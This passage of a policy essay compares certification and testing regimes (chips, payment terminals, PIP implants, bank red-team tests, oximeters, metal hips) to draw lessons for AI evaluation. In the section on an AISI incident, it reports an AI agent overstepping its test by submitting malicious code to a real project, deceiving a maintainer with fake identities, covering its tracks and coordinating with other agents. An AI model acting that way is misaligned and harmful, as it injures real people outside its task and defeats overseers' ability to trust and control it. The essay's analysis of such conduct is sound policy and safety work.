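BSI's certificate of July 2025 covers four versions of the relevant software, three from Roche's list of affected versions and one from the list of new ones. BSI reports that no attack by a "high" attacker succeeded, provided that customers apply all the measures the developer requires. The manuals for the three older versions date from August 2024, after Infineon had learned of the flaw, so they may include instructions for avoiding it. If so, the certificate can be correct even if a product containing the chip is vulnerable because its maker didn't follow the manual.

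As under FIPS 140, a certificate applies to a specific version, and this one is valid until July 2030. BSI recommends regular reassessment, for example every year, when other products rely on the result. It can also revoke a certificate if someone finds an exploitable flaw. These powers are useful, but they mostly apply after an outsider has already searched for flaws.

Common Criteria is now the basis of an EU certification scheme. According to a later BSI report, only national authorities can issue certificates at the scheme's "high" level, although in Germany the process begins with an application from a developer, vendor or distributor. In *EUCC-3087-2026-04-0004* (2026), BSI certified another chip family that appears in Roche's 2024 paper. TÜV Informationstechnik, the laboratory that did the 2025 evaluation, also did this one.

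### Payment terminals and the choice of laboratory

The Infineon flaw was hard to find, but a more troubling case involved an easy attack on payment terminals. *Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008), a Cambridge study, examined two common terminals into which shoppers insert a card and type their PIN. Someone with basic technical skills could record the card details and PIN and then make a fake card. Visa had approved both terminals, and Ingenico also advertised a Common Criteria evaluation of its terminal, the i3300.

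An attack on a Chip and PIN terminal was supposed to cost at least $25,000, but according to the passage quoted in ITPro's *Chip and PIN terminals hacked*, it took "a bent paperclip, a needle, a short length of wire" and some creative thinking. The anti-tampering parts mostly worked as their designers intended, but they left a gap that gave access to an unencrypted data line. A tester checking each part against its specification could pass them all and miss the gap, while a thief has no reason to limit the search to what the specification covers.

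The researchers blamed the certification process as well as the terminals' design. When they investigated, they couldn't find out which laboratory had evaluated the Ingenico terminal, and they were refused the evaluation report. *How Certification Systems Fail* (2012), a later article on the case, says the laboratory's name and the report should have been public and that the evaluation had not been done properly.

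Their explanation was largely about incentives. The maker hires the laboratory and wants a certificate quickly and cheaply. A laboratory that finds more faults than its competitors makes evaluations slower and more expensive, so it may lose customers. Anderson had made this argument in 2001 in *Why Information Security Is Hard*, predicting that makers would shop around for the laboratory likely to be most lenient with their product.

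Losses from fraud fell mainly on people other than the maker and the laboratory. British banks at the time often refused to refund a withdrawal made with the correct PIN, arguing that the customer must have been careless. Neither the maker nor the laboratory would normally have to compensate that customer.

A laboratory has reasons to be careful, including its reputation and the risk of losing its licence. But concern for its reputation makes a laboratory careful only if customers know which one did the work. Supervision is also limited, because an official reading a report can see which tests the laboratory ran but not the ones a more determined tester would have thought of.

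### Breast implants and announced audits

An assessor also needs to search harder when the maker is lying. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its approved documents. By the time French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, several hundred thousand women worldwide had the company's implants.

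PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a different company from the one that tested Infineon's chips. TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system and the design documents for the implants. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited the factory eight times, always with advance notice, but never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested.

This made the fraud fairly easy to hide. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that staff had concealed the industrial gel and the related paperwork before auditors arrived. The auditors saw a quality system that looked sound on paper. If they had compared the company's purchases of approved gel with its sales of implants, they might have noticed that the quantities didn't match. French inspectors eventually visited because surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

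A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland. In February 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in her case (C-219/15) that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. It had to take all necessary steps only if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. National law would determine whether patients could claim compensation.

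That rule is hard to apply to a successful fraud, because the fraud removes the evidence that would have triggered a search. It is also hard to apply when an honest maker has overlooked a fault. Infineon's laboratories, for example, had no warning sign that would have led them to spend another six months on one calculation.

In France, by contrast, the highest civil court overturned a ruling that had cleared TÜV Rheinland in October 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal held the company liable for negligence in May 2021. TÜV Rheinland maintained throughout that PIP had deceived it too. Such liability gives an assessor a financial reason to look harder, but the 2021 ruling came more than ten years after the implants left the market.

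The European Commission acted sooner, recommending in 2013 that notified bodies visit medical device makers unannounced at least once every three years and test samples. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation made unannounced audits compulsory but lowered the minimum to one every five years. These audits would have made PIP's method much riskier. They help less with faults the maker doesn't know about, because the maker isn't hiding anything.

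### Attacks that banks have to commission

Financial regulation provides the best evidence that a legal requirement can produce a serious search for weaknesses. In 2014, the Bank of England introduced CBEST, under which hired testers imitate real attackers and try to break into a bank's systems. The European Central Bank (ECB) published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, made such tests a legal duty for the larger financial firms that authorities select.

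The attack does not come from a standard list:

- The bank identifies the services it can't afford to lose, such as payments, and the authority approves the scope of the test.
- A specialist firm studies which criminals or states are likely to attack this particular bank, and how. It turns what it learns into several scenarios.
- Testers use the scenarios to attack the live systems on which customers depend. A small control team inside the bank knows about the test, but the staff who defend the systems do not.
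- If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a *leg-up*, such as a password or access to one computer, so that they can go on to test the next line of defence.
- Afterwards, attackers and defenders go through what happened, and the bank writes a plan for fixing the weaknesses.

DORA requires a test at least every three years, though an authority can change the interval. Detailed rules adopted in 2025 require at least 12 weeks of active attack. The outside testing team must have a leader with at least five years of relevant experience and two other members with at least two years each. Large banks that the ECB supervises directly must use outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff but must hire outsiders for every third test.

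The rules don't set a price, but three people working full-time for 12 weeks (180 working days in total) would cost €270,000 at an assumed rate of €1,500 a day. The bank must also pay for the study of likely attackers, its own staff's time and the repairs. A large bank can afford this every three years, but a small firm would struggle to pay for it with every software update.

The ECB says banks do not pass or fail these tests. The authority attests that the bank carried out the test properly, and supervisors track the repairs. The bank can therefore meet the testing requirement even if the attackers reach every target.

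The published results suggest that testers do find weaknesses. The Bank of England's summaries of CBEST tests describe recurring ones, including poorly protected passwords, excessive access rights, out-of-date systems and staff whom the testers tricked. The summaries don't name the banks, and the full reports stay confidential because they would help criminals. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often testers reach their targets, whether some testing firms are much better than others, or whether tested banks suffer fewer successful attacks. The tests are good evidence that a law can produce adversarial effort without dictating the attack, but weaker evidence about how much safer that effort makes banks.

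### Payment, choice and consequences

Banks and chip makers both pay for their tests and hire the testers, so that alone can't explain why one system seems to encourage a harder search than the other.

| Test | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | What the tester gains by finding a fault | Whether a finding means failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | Maker | Maker, from licensed laboratories | Little, and perhaps fewer future customers | Yes, unless the maker fixes it |
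| Audit of PIP | Maker | Maker, from notified bodies | Little, and perhaps fewer future customers | Potentially |
| Attack on a bank | Bank | Bank, within rules on skill and experience | A reputation for breaking in | No, but the bank must deal with it |
| Outside evaluation under the EU's Code | Not fixed, but the evaluator must not depend on the developer | Developer | Credibility and sometimes a publication | Not automatically |

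How hard assessors search probably depends a great deal on what happens when they find a fault. A chip maker that learns of a fault in the last week of an evaluation faces a delayed product launch. A bank that learns of one gets a list of repairs, and would much rather a tester found the fault than a thief. A testing firm that never managed to break in would also have trouble persuading the next bank to hire it.

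Who chooses and pays auditors can still affect what they report, as an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, showed. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared factories that hired their own auditors, as usual, with factories to which the researchers randomly assigned auditors. The assigned auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. The assigned auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

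The researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so we can't tell from the experiment which change mattered most. The auditors were also misreporting something easy to measure, whereas a laboratory may honestly overlook a subtle flaw. Assigning laboratories at random would not make them search more imaginatively.

### What AI evaluators can borrow

The outside evaluations required by the Code resemble the bank tests in that a worrying result feeds into the developer's risk assessment but doesn't automatically block the model. If a standard required a model to pass the same evaluation before release, the developer would have more reason to prefer an evaluator who finds little. Evaluators might still report many bad results, but the developer would have less interest in hearing them.

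A developer also has less to lose than a bank from a fault that testers miss. A bank loses money and customers when criminals break in, but when someone uses an AI model to attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on the hospital and its patients. In this respect AI developers are more like the makers of the payment terminals, so requiring them to commission tests may not be enough unless someone else has a say in who carries them out.

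The bank model fits tests of safeguards better than tests of capability. If testers find a prompt that gets around a model's refusals, the developer can repair the safeguard and let them try again. If they find that the model can take over a company's network, the developer may have no quick fix, and the regulator has to decide whether the remaining safeguards are good enough. A rule that findings never have consequences would be indefensible for a model that could help cause mass deaths.

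A law could instead separate the search for faults from the decision about release. Evaluators would report what they achieved and how, without giving a verdict, and a regulator would decide whether the developer could release the model, needed to add safeguards or had to wait. Developers would get time to fix faults they disclosed promptly, where that was safe, and would face a penalty for concealing faults or restricting the search. The developer would still worry about the regulator's decision, but the evaluator would have no pass mark to help the developer reach.

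Payment could follow the Gujarat experiment, with developers paying into a common fund and the regulator randomly assigning evaluators from a list of qualified ones. The fee could include a bonus for each serious failure that a second team reproduced. Without that check, evaluators might collect bonuses for trivial or ambiguous results. Random assignment would also be risky in a field with few specialists, since a team that is excellent at biology might be mediocre at hacking. The regulator would need to assign teams within each specialism and accept that some lists would be very short.

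Leg-ups would also be useful in AI evaluations. The Code already requires something similar, that evaluators get the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, and their reports could also state what other help they had. In the UK's Zero Energy hacking test, a router error gave models a leg-up, whereas the control team in a bank test would have given that help deliberately and recorded it.

The lesson from PIP is to check that the product on sale is the one the assessor examined. A regulator could query the public version of a model without warning and compare its behaviour with that of the version the evaluators tested. This wouldn't prove the two were identical, but it would make a quiet substitution riskier. Unannounced access to training records would also help, as access to PIP's purchasing records might have.

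EUCLEAK suggests letting people outside the official system test too. Roche had no contract with Infineon and less access than any of the laboratories, but could choose the target and return to it after a failed attempt. An AI law could protect independent researchers who test public models in good faith, and require developers to respond to their reports by a deadline. The researchers' findings would also help check the official evaluators' work.

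### Planting faults for assessors to find

The dispute is about how much certification weakens evaluators' search for faults. Studying real products can't settle it because nobody knows how many faults they contain. Researchers could instead train models with known hidden faults, such as a hacking ability that appears only after a certain kind of prompt, and give them to qualified evaluators to see how many of the faults they find.

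Half the evaluators would work for a developer that chose them and might hire them again, and a regulator would assign the other half. Within each half, some would work under a rule that a finding blocks release, and others under a rule that it leads to repairs. All would have the same access, budget and time. If evaluators found 80% of the faults under one arrangement and 40% under the other, about 23 models per arrangement would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and smaller differences would take many more models.

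If a blocking rule reduced the number of faults that evaluators found, legislators should separate the search for faults from the decision to pass or fail a system. If the drop came from letting developers choose their evaluators, legislators could keep the pass mark and have someone else choose. If neither had much effect, the critics would have overestimated the effect of incentives, and money would be better spent on training evaluators and giving them more time.

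Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and evaluators who know they are in an experiment may try unusually hard. A regulator could reduce the second problem by secretly including an occasional model with planted faults in the evaluators' ordinary work. Certification bodies could provide related evidence now by publishing the number of serious faults each laboratory finds before certification and the number outsiders find afterwards. For Infineon's chips, only the number found by outsiders is public.

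## Coverage: what a fixed test leaves out

An experiment with planted faults measures how well assessors find the kinds of fault the experimenters thought of. Coverage, the share of possible harms that testing would reveal, also depends on the kinds nobody thought of. A standard can reduce coverage by requiring tests on too narrow a range of people, by letting a product skip a test because it resembles an older one, or by leaving a hazard off its list. Medical devices provide well-documented cases of the first two, and European standardisation shows how a committee decides which hazards to list.

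### Pulse oximeters and dark skin

A pulse oximeter estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying by shining red and infrared light through a fingertip. Doctors use the reading to decide who needs extra oxygen or a hospital bed. Skin pigment absorbs some of the light, so the reading can be less accurate on dark skin.

To test an oximeter, a laboratory gives healthy volunteers air with less and less oxygen. At each step, staff compare the device's reading with a measurement from a sample of arterial blood. The international standard, ISO 80601-2-61, limits the root-mean-square error to 4 percentage points for blood oxygen levels between 70% and 100%.

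In its 2013 guidance, the FDA recommended a stricter limit of 3 points for most fingertip devices. It also recommended at least 200 readings from at least ten people. Two of those people, or 15% of the group if that was more, should have dark skin.

Two people are too few to show how a device performs on dark skin in general, and pooling everyone's readings can hide a large error even in those two. Suppose an oximeter has a typical error of 2 points on eight people with light skin and 5 points on two people with dark skin. The pooled error is √(0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × 5²), or about 2.9 points, so the device passes. With the same readings on light skin, it would meet the ISO limit even if the typical error on the two people with dark skin were 8 points.

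In December 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a study in the New England Journal of Medicine comparing hospital patients' oximeter readings with their blood samples. When the oximeter read between 92% and 96%, which would usually reassure a doctor, the blood sample showed a true oxygen level below 88% for 11.7% of readings in Black patients and 3.6% in white patients. In a second set of data, from intensive care patients at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

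The researchers had records of patients' race rather than their skin colour, and up to ten minutes could pass between an oximeter reading and the blood sample. A patient's oxygen level can change in that time, but such changes wouldn't easily explain why oximeters missed low oxygen about three times as often in one group as in the other.

Other researchers had reported larger errors in Black patients as early as 1990. The FDA's guidance even addressed this hazard, but it called for too few Black participants in the test and set no separate error limit for them. A standard can therefore list a hazard even though its test has almost no chance of detecting it.

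In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that would raise the minimum from 10 people to 150, at least a quarter of them with dark skin, and have makers compare accuracy across skin tones. The guidance was still a draft at the end of 2025, so the 2013 version remained the FDA's formal recommendation five years after the Michigan study.

Some medical AI may have a similar problem. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) collected 1,105 public summaries of AI-enabled devices that the FDA had cleared since 2021. They excluded 586 in which they found nothing relevant to their criteria for trustworthy AI. Of the remaining 519, only 130 (25%) described any work on fairness, such as measuring accuracy in different groups of patients. Those 130 were 12% of all the summaries collected.

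The share rose from 13% of the studied summaries for 2021 to 34% for 2025. A company may also have tested different groups without mentioning it in its summary. But an earlier review that Salih and colleagues cite found that race or ethnicity was reported for only 3.6% of the datasets used to validate 692 devices, so doctors often can't tell whether a device has been tested on patients like theirs.

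A chatbot could meet an overall pass mark while giving unsafe answers in less common languages, just as a model can meet China's 90% rate while failing on a single risk. Setting a separate pass mark for each language would help more than adding languages to the sample.

### Metal hips that passed by resemblance

Most medical devices that need FDA clearance reach the American market without a clinical trial. Under section 510(k) of the US food and drug law, a maker can instead show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a *predicate*, a device already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use, but it may use different technology if the differences raise no new kinds of safety questions and the maker shows, usually with laboratory data, that it is as safe and effective as the predicate. Once cleared, the device can serve as a predicate for others.

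Some metal-on-metal hips, in which a metal ball moves in a metal socket, were on sale before the device law of 1976. The FDA therefore allowed new designs to use the 510(k) route for decades, even though it placed these hips in its highest risk class. It began requiring full applications for approval only in 2016.

The ASR XL, made by the Johnson & Johnson company DePuy, was one of the designs the FDA cleared because they resembled earlier devices. In a 2013 article in the New England Journal of Medicine, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced its ancestry through 95 earlier devices and more than five decades. The oldest included metal hips that surgeons had largely abandoned because too many failed. The ASR XL's features had precedents, but nobody had tested this combination of a large metal head and a shallow metal cup in a clinical trial before the FDA cleared it.

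As the parts rubbed together, they released metal particles that could damage the surrounding muscle and bone. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. The joint registry for England and Wales showed that surgeons had replaced 13% of ASR XL hips within five years. In the registry's next annual report, the figure was 29% within six years. Under British guidance at the time, no more than 10% should need replacing within ten years.

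Other metal-on-metal hips did better than the ASR XL but still worse than the alternatives. In a 2012 Lancet analysis of the same registry, the five-year replacement rate for younger women was 6.1% with a common size of metal-on-metal hip and 1.6% with a metal ball in a plastic socket.

Like the 510(k) route, the European and Australian systems missed the danger and allowed the ASR hips, though under different rules. Laboratory wear tests could miss it too, since the shallow cup wore much faster if the surgeon had placed it at a steep angle. Records of operations after sale revealed the problem. Australia's joint registry was already reporting high replacement rates for the ASR in 2007.

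A trial that followed 300 patients for five years before sale would almost certainly have revealed a replacement rate of 13%, but it would have delayed every new hip by at least five years, including any that were better than the old ones. The 510(k) route exists to avoid such delays. The FDA asked the US Institute of Medicine to review the route, and in 2011 the institute's committee concluded that resemblance to an earlier device could not establish that a new one was safe and effective. The committee recommended replacing the route, but the FDA kept it.

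The EU's Code of Practice relies on the same kind of inference when it lets developers of "similarly safe or safer" models skip outside evaluators. Its exemption is stricter than the FDA's rule in most respects. The FDA allows a device to serve as a predicate even if that device was cleared only because it resembled another, and a poor record in use did not by itself disqualify a hip implant. The Code requires a full risk assessment for newer reference models, which should prevent a chain of 95 steps, and a model can lose its reference status if someone discovers that it is dangerous.

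The remaining weakness is that a maker compares only the properties it knows are important. DePuy could compare materials, dimensions and results from a wear simulator, but the danger came from how the parts behaved together in patients. Comparing two AI models' benchmark scores has the same limitation.

AI also lacks anything like a joint registry, where a surgeon who replaces a failed hip implant can record which model it was. When criminals break into a hospital's network, the hospital usually can't tell which AI model helped them, if any did. If an exempt model turned out to be more dangerous than its predecessor, the evidence might never reach the developer or the AI Office.

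### Who decides which hazards count

Before a committee can write a test, it has to decide what the test is for. For example, someone has to decide whether it is acceptable for a standard on bias in hiring software to require separate results for men and women but not for disabled applicants. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the AI Act's standards in September 2025. Its opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, describes such decisions as "broader discretionary choices" that go beyond technical ones.

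JTC 21, the joint committee that drafts the standards, doesn't publish a list of its members. In *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reports finding 143 people online, mainly through LinkedIn, who claimed to take part. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. More than half of the company employees worked for European firms, but Microsoft and IBM had four people each.

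In a written answer quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". But a year later, replying to the Ombudsman, the Commission cited a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025. According to its results, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

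The membership may have changed between the counts, but their methods also differ. A LinkedIn search favours people who advertise their work, while a questionnaire counts only people who answer it. One count could also have classed independent consultants as business when the other did not. Outsiders can't resolve the disagreement because the questionnaire's results are on a closed platform. The Commission can't resolve it from the membership list either, because the list shows the national standards body that appointed each expert but not their employer.

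Whether people act separately matters more than how many there are. A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch, and so have employees in several delegations. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who supported the same point and turned out to have the same line manager. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), Microsoft employees regularly headed the German, UK and Irish delegations.

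Companies can also influence a standard by providing the first text. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said drafting often starts from an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company with an internal policy can offer it, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change. A hazard the policy leaves out may then be missing from the draft unless someone else raises it.

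These accounts come from a group that campaigns against corporate influence, and several of its sources are anonymous. The Commission replies that standards need technical experts from industry, and that companies are the main users of standards. It also points to other groups that have a say. Small Business Standards, an association for small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU pays ANEC about €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of all kinds, and the European Trade Union Confederation about €366,000.

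In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the Commission. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open the minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests. It suggested the rules for the Commission's own expert groups as a model.

The Commission rejected that model. Members of its expert groups have to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That is a good reason not to copy that rule, but it doesn't explain why the public shouldn't know who employs the drafters. The Commission's only comment on disclosing employers was that someone would have to assess the effect on the standards bodies' business model.

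The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. But Anjinho stressed the importance of transparency and suggested ways the Commission could encourage the standards bodies to be more open.

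The decision concerns how the Commission behaved, so it doesn't settle whether the standards cover the right hazards. A committee with many company employees could still write a thorough list of hazards, and one without them might lack the knowledge to do so. Public minutes would help outsiders judge the standards' coverage.

### How the Commission corrected EN 18031

The Commission's review can catch some gaps, as it did with EN 18031, a three-part CEN-CENELEC standard on the cybersecurity of radio equipment. Since 1 August 2025, internet-connected devices such as phones, smartwatches and baby monitors have had to meet EU legal requirements on protecting networks, personal data and payments. In January 2025, the Commission cited EN 18031 in the Official Journal but withheld the presumption of conformity in several situations.

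| Gap in the standard | What the Commission decided |
|---|---|
| Users could choose not to set a password | No presumption for devices that allow this |
| Some ways of controlling access to toys and childcare devices did not ensure that parents or guardians had control | No presumption for devices without such control |
| Equipment that handles money could rely on any one of several methods to secure its updates | No presumption from this part, because no single method was enough |

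The Commission restricted the standard rather than rewriting it or sending the whole text back, so makers whose devices avoided these gaps could still use it on time and assess their devices without outside help. If a device fell into one of the gaps, its maker had to go to a notified body, which would examine the device against the law itself.

This correction was quick and proportionate, and it supports the Ombudsman's view that the review has substance. It worked because the law already mentioned personal data and fraud, and an official could compare the standard with those aims. The drafters had also stated in the text that a password could be skipped, so a careful reader could find the option.

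The omission of an unknown hazard is harder to correct. If neither the law nor the standard mentions a way for AI models to cause harm, the Commission has no clause to restrict. Officials could still notice the omission by following the latest research, but they would then be relying on someone else's open-ended testing.

### An attack that nobody was testing for

The UK AI Security Institute came across such a hazard in July 2026 while comparing an existing simulated network with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. In each run, an AI agent had to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. The institute had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and given the agents internet access so they could download tools.

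On 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, staff examined the run and found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It had researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code.

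The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and then reviewed them. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, acting outside the test in 9 of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left.

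The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, and the conditions were unusual. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended scope, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

A fixed protocol for this test would probably have specified the network, the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring method. The laboratory would have recorded whether each agent found the protected data. If an agent had spent hours deceiving a software maintainer but never found the data, the laboratory would have recorded a failure, which is the reassuring result in a dangerous-capability test.

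The institute's own test plan wasn't designed to detect this behaviour either. The security team found it through general monitoring, up to three days after it began, and only because the agent's use of Tor triggered an alert. The case shows the value of realistic conditions, full records and staff who were free to drop the original question and investigate something else, but it doesn't show that researchers designed a better test than a committee would have.

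That freedom led to further findings when Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar problems, though less prominently.

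A standard could now include a test that counts how often a model attacks a fake software project. As with the flaw in Infineon's chips, repeating the discovery is much easier than making it. The drafters would have to decide whether an attack counts if the model appeared to believe that nobody was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such an attack as important evidence anyway, and a compliance test could use that as a clear rule.

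A standard could also require the conditions that made the discovery possible. Laboratories would keep complete records of what an agent did and which outside computers it contacted, have someone review those records, and report any harmful action outside the task, whatever the agent's score. Two laboratories might disagree about what to report, but an official could check that both had kept and read the records. This would widen coverage without requiring anyone to predict the next hazard.

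Fixed rules would have helped with safety, too. The institute admits that it didn't revisit its decision on internet access quickly enough as models improved. It now plans to require a justification for granting access and to monitor tests as they run. A ban on internet access would have protected the maintainer but also prevented the discovery. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. A convincing simulation of the internet would satisfy that rule and still give a model the chance to misbehave.

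### Hazards that some developers would skip

Supporters of standards can reply that these cases compare a fixed test with an ideal one, and that even a test that misses a problem in some patients is better than no test. Without the rules for pulse oximeters, some makers might have tested nobody with dark skin, and some might not have compared their devices with blood samples. In 2016, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco tested six cheap oximeters that the FDA had not cleared and found that several gave highly inaccurate readings.

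The same applies to AI. Several large developers have disclosed nothing about how they elicit a model's dangerous abilities, and a compulsory list of hazards would make each of them look for those hazards. The list could also include hazards that companies would rather leave out, such as harmful manipulation, which the Code of Practice includes.

Whether coverage rises overall depends on what the careful developers do. Suppose three careful developers each test for 20 hazards, and five others each test for 4. Adding up the number of hazards each developer tests for gives 80. A standard then requires all eight to test for the same 12 hazards, including those 4.

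The total rises to 120 if the careful developers carry on as before, and to 96 if they cut back to the 12 required hazards. By this measure the standard is an improvement in either case, but in the second case nobody tests for the other 8 hazards any more. If one of them appears in a new model, no developer will find it before release, so none will be able to warn the others.

A regulator therefore needs to track both how many developers test for each known hazard and how many hazards at least one developer tests for. A compulsory list raises the first number. To keep the second from falling, the law could require developers to spend part of their testing time on hazards outside the list and to share what they find, as the UK's institute did. This would work only if evaluators chose these hazards, because developers could otherwise pick ones they already knew their models didn't have.

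Covering more hazards is also harder when a standard specifies each test precisely. A committee can add a hazard to a list, as the Code does, much sooner than it can agree on a test method and a pass mark. If it lists only hazards that have a settled test method, it will leave out many of those that researchers understand least.

### Estimating what a test misses

Nobody has a full list of the ways an AI model could cause harm. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, then count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If few of the fish in the second catch are marked, the lake must contain many more fish than they have caught. Software engineers use the same method to estimate how many faults their reviewers have missed.

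For an AI model, one team would follow the standard, and another would search freely without seeing the first team's results. If the teams find *a* and *b* serious problems, and *m* problems appear on both lists, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *m*. Suppose the standard test finds 12 problems, the free search finds 15, and 6 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 30, of which the standard test found 40%, the free search 50%, and the two together 70%.

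The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every problem is equally easy to find. In practice both teams will tend to find the obvious problems, which increases the overlap, so the formula underestimates the total number of problems and overestimates coverage. The result is most useful as a warning, because a standard test that scores only 40% even on an overestimate is clearly missing a lot. Repeating the comparison every year would show whether coverage was falling as models changed.

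A regulator could check the exemption for similar models more directly by choosing some exempt models at random and giving them the full outside evaluation. If evaluators examined 40 and found no material increase in risk, the regulator could be 95% confident that the evaluation would detect one in fewer than about 7% of exempt models. Finding even one such increase would be a reason to tighten the benchmark comparison. Checking 40 models would be expensive, and it might take years for that many to qualify for the exemption.

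To find out whether careful developers cut back, someone would have to record which hazards each company tests for before a standard takes effect and again a year or two later. Companies could give the AI Office these lists in confidence, along with the time they spent on hazards no rule required them to examine. The Office would need to collect the first list before any standard for general-purpose models takes effect, because without it, it would be almost impossible to tell whether the standard had led companies to test for more hazards or fewer.

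## What legal force does to developers' safety frameworks

Developers' safety frameworks already allow a rough comparison of what companies promised before and after those promises gained legal force. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and other developers followed with their own. For more than two years, they could change or ignore these policies at little legal risk. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large developer that departs from its framework. If the risk of fines makes developers promise less, their newer frameworks should contain weaker commitments than their older ones.

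### From a threshold to a decision

A framework usually works in four steps. The developer describes a *capability threshold*, an ability that would make a model dangerous without extra protection, such as helping someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. It then tests whether a model has reached the threshold. If the model has, the developer adds safeguards, such as software that blocks dangerous requests or tighter security around the model's *weights*, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Senior staff then decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model.

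Tests alone rarely settle whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic turned on its stronger safeguards in May 2025 without being sure that any model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI was similarly cautious about Astra in August 2026, when internal tests and expert assessments left it unable to rule out "critical" hacking abilities, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

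### Which laws bind developers to a framework

California's law, often called SB 53, places its main duties on developers that build very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk counts only if the model contributes by giving expert help with weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful oversight, or escaping control.

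Developers must also summarise their risk assessment when they release a new or substantially changed model. According to the law firm O’Melveny, developers must regularly report to the state's emergency services office on risks from models they use internally. If they materially change their framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons for the change.

The law largely lets developers choose their own thresholds, tests and safeguards. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators responded to opposition by removing the audit requirement and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million.

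New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

In the EU, developers that sign the Code of Practice must adopt a state-of-the-art safety framework, follow it and reassess it at least once a year. The Code is voluntary, so any fine would be for breaking the AI Act itself.

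| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | The Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

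For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million, while the maximum California fine for a single violation would be $1 million. California could find several violations, and such a finding would embarrass the company, but the fine alone would probably cost much less than delaying a major model by a few weeks.

### A separate document for the law

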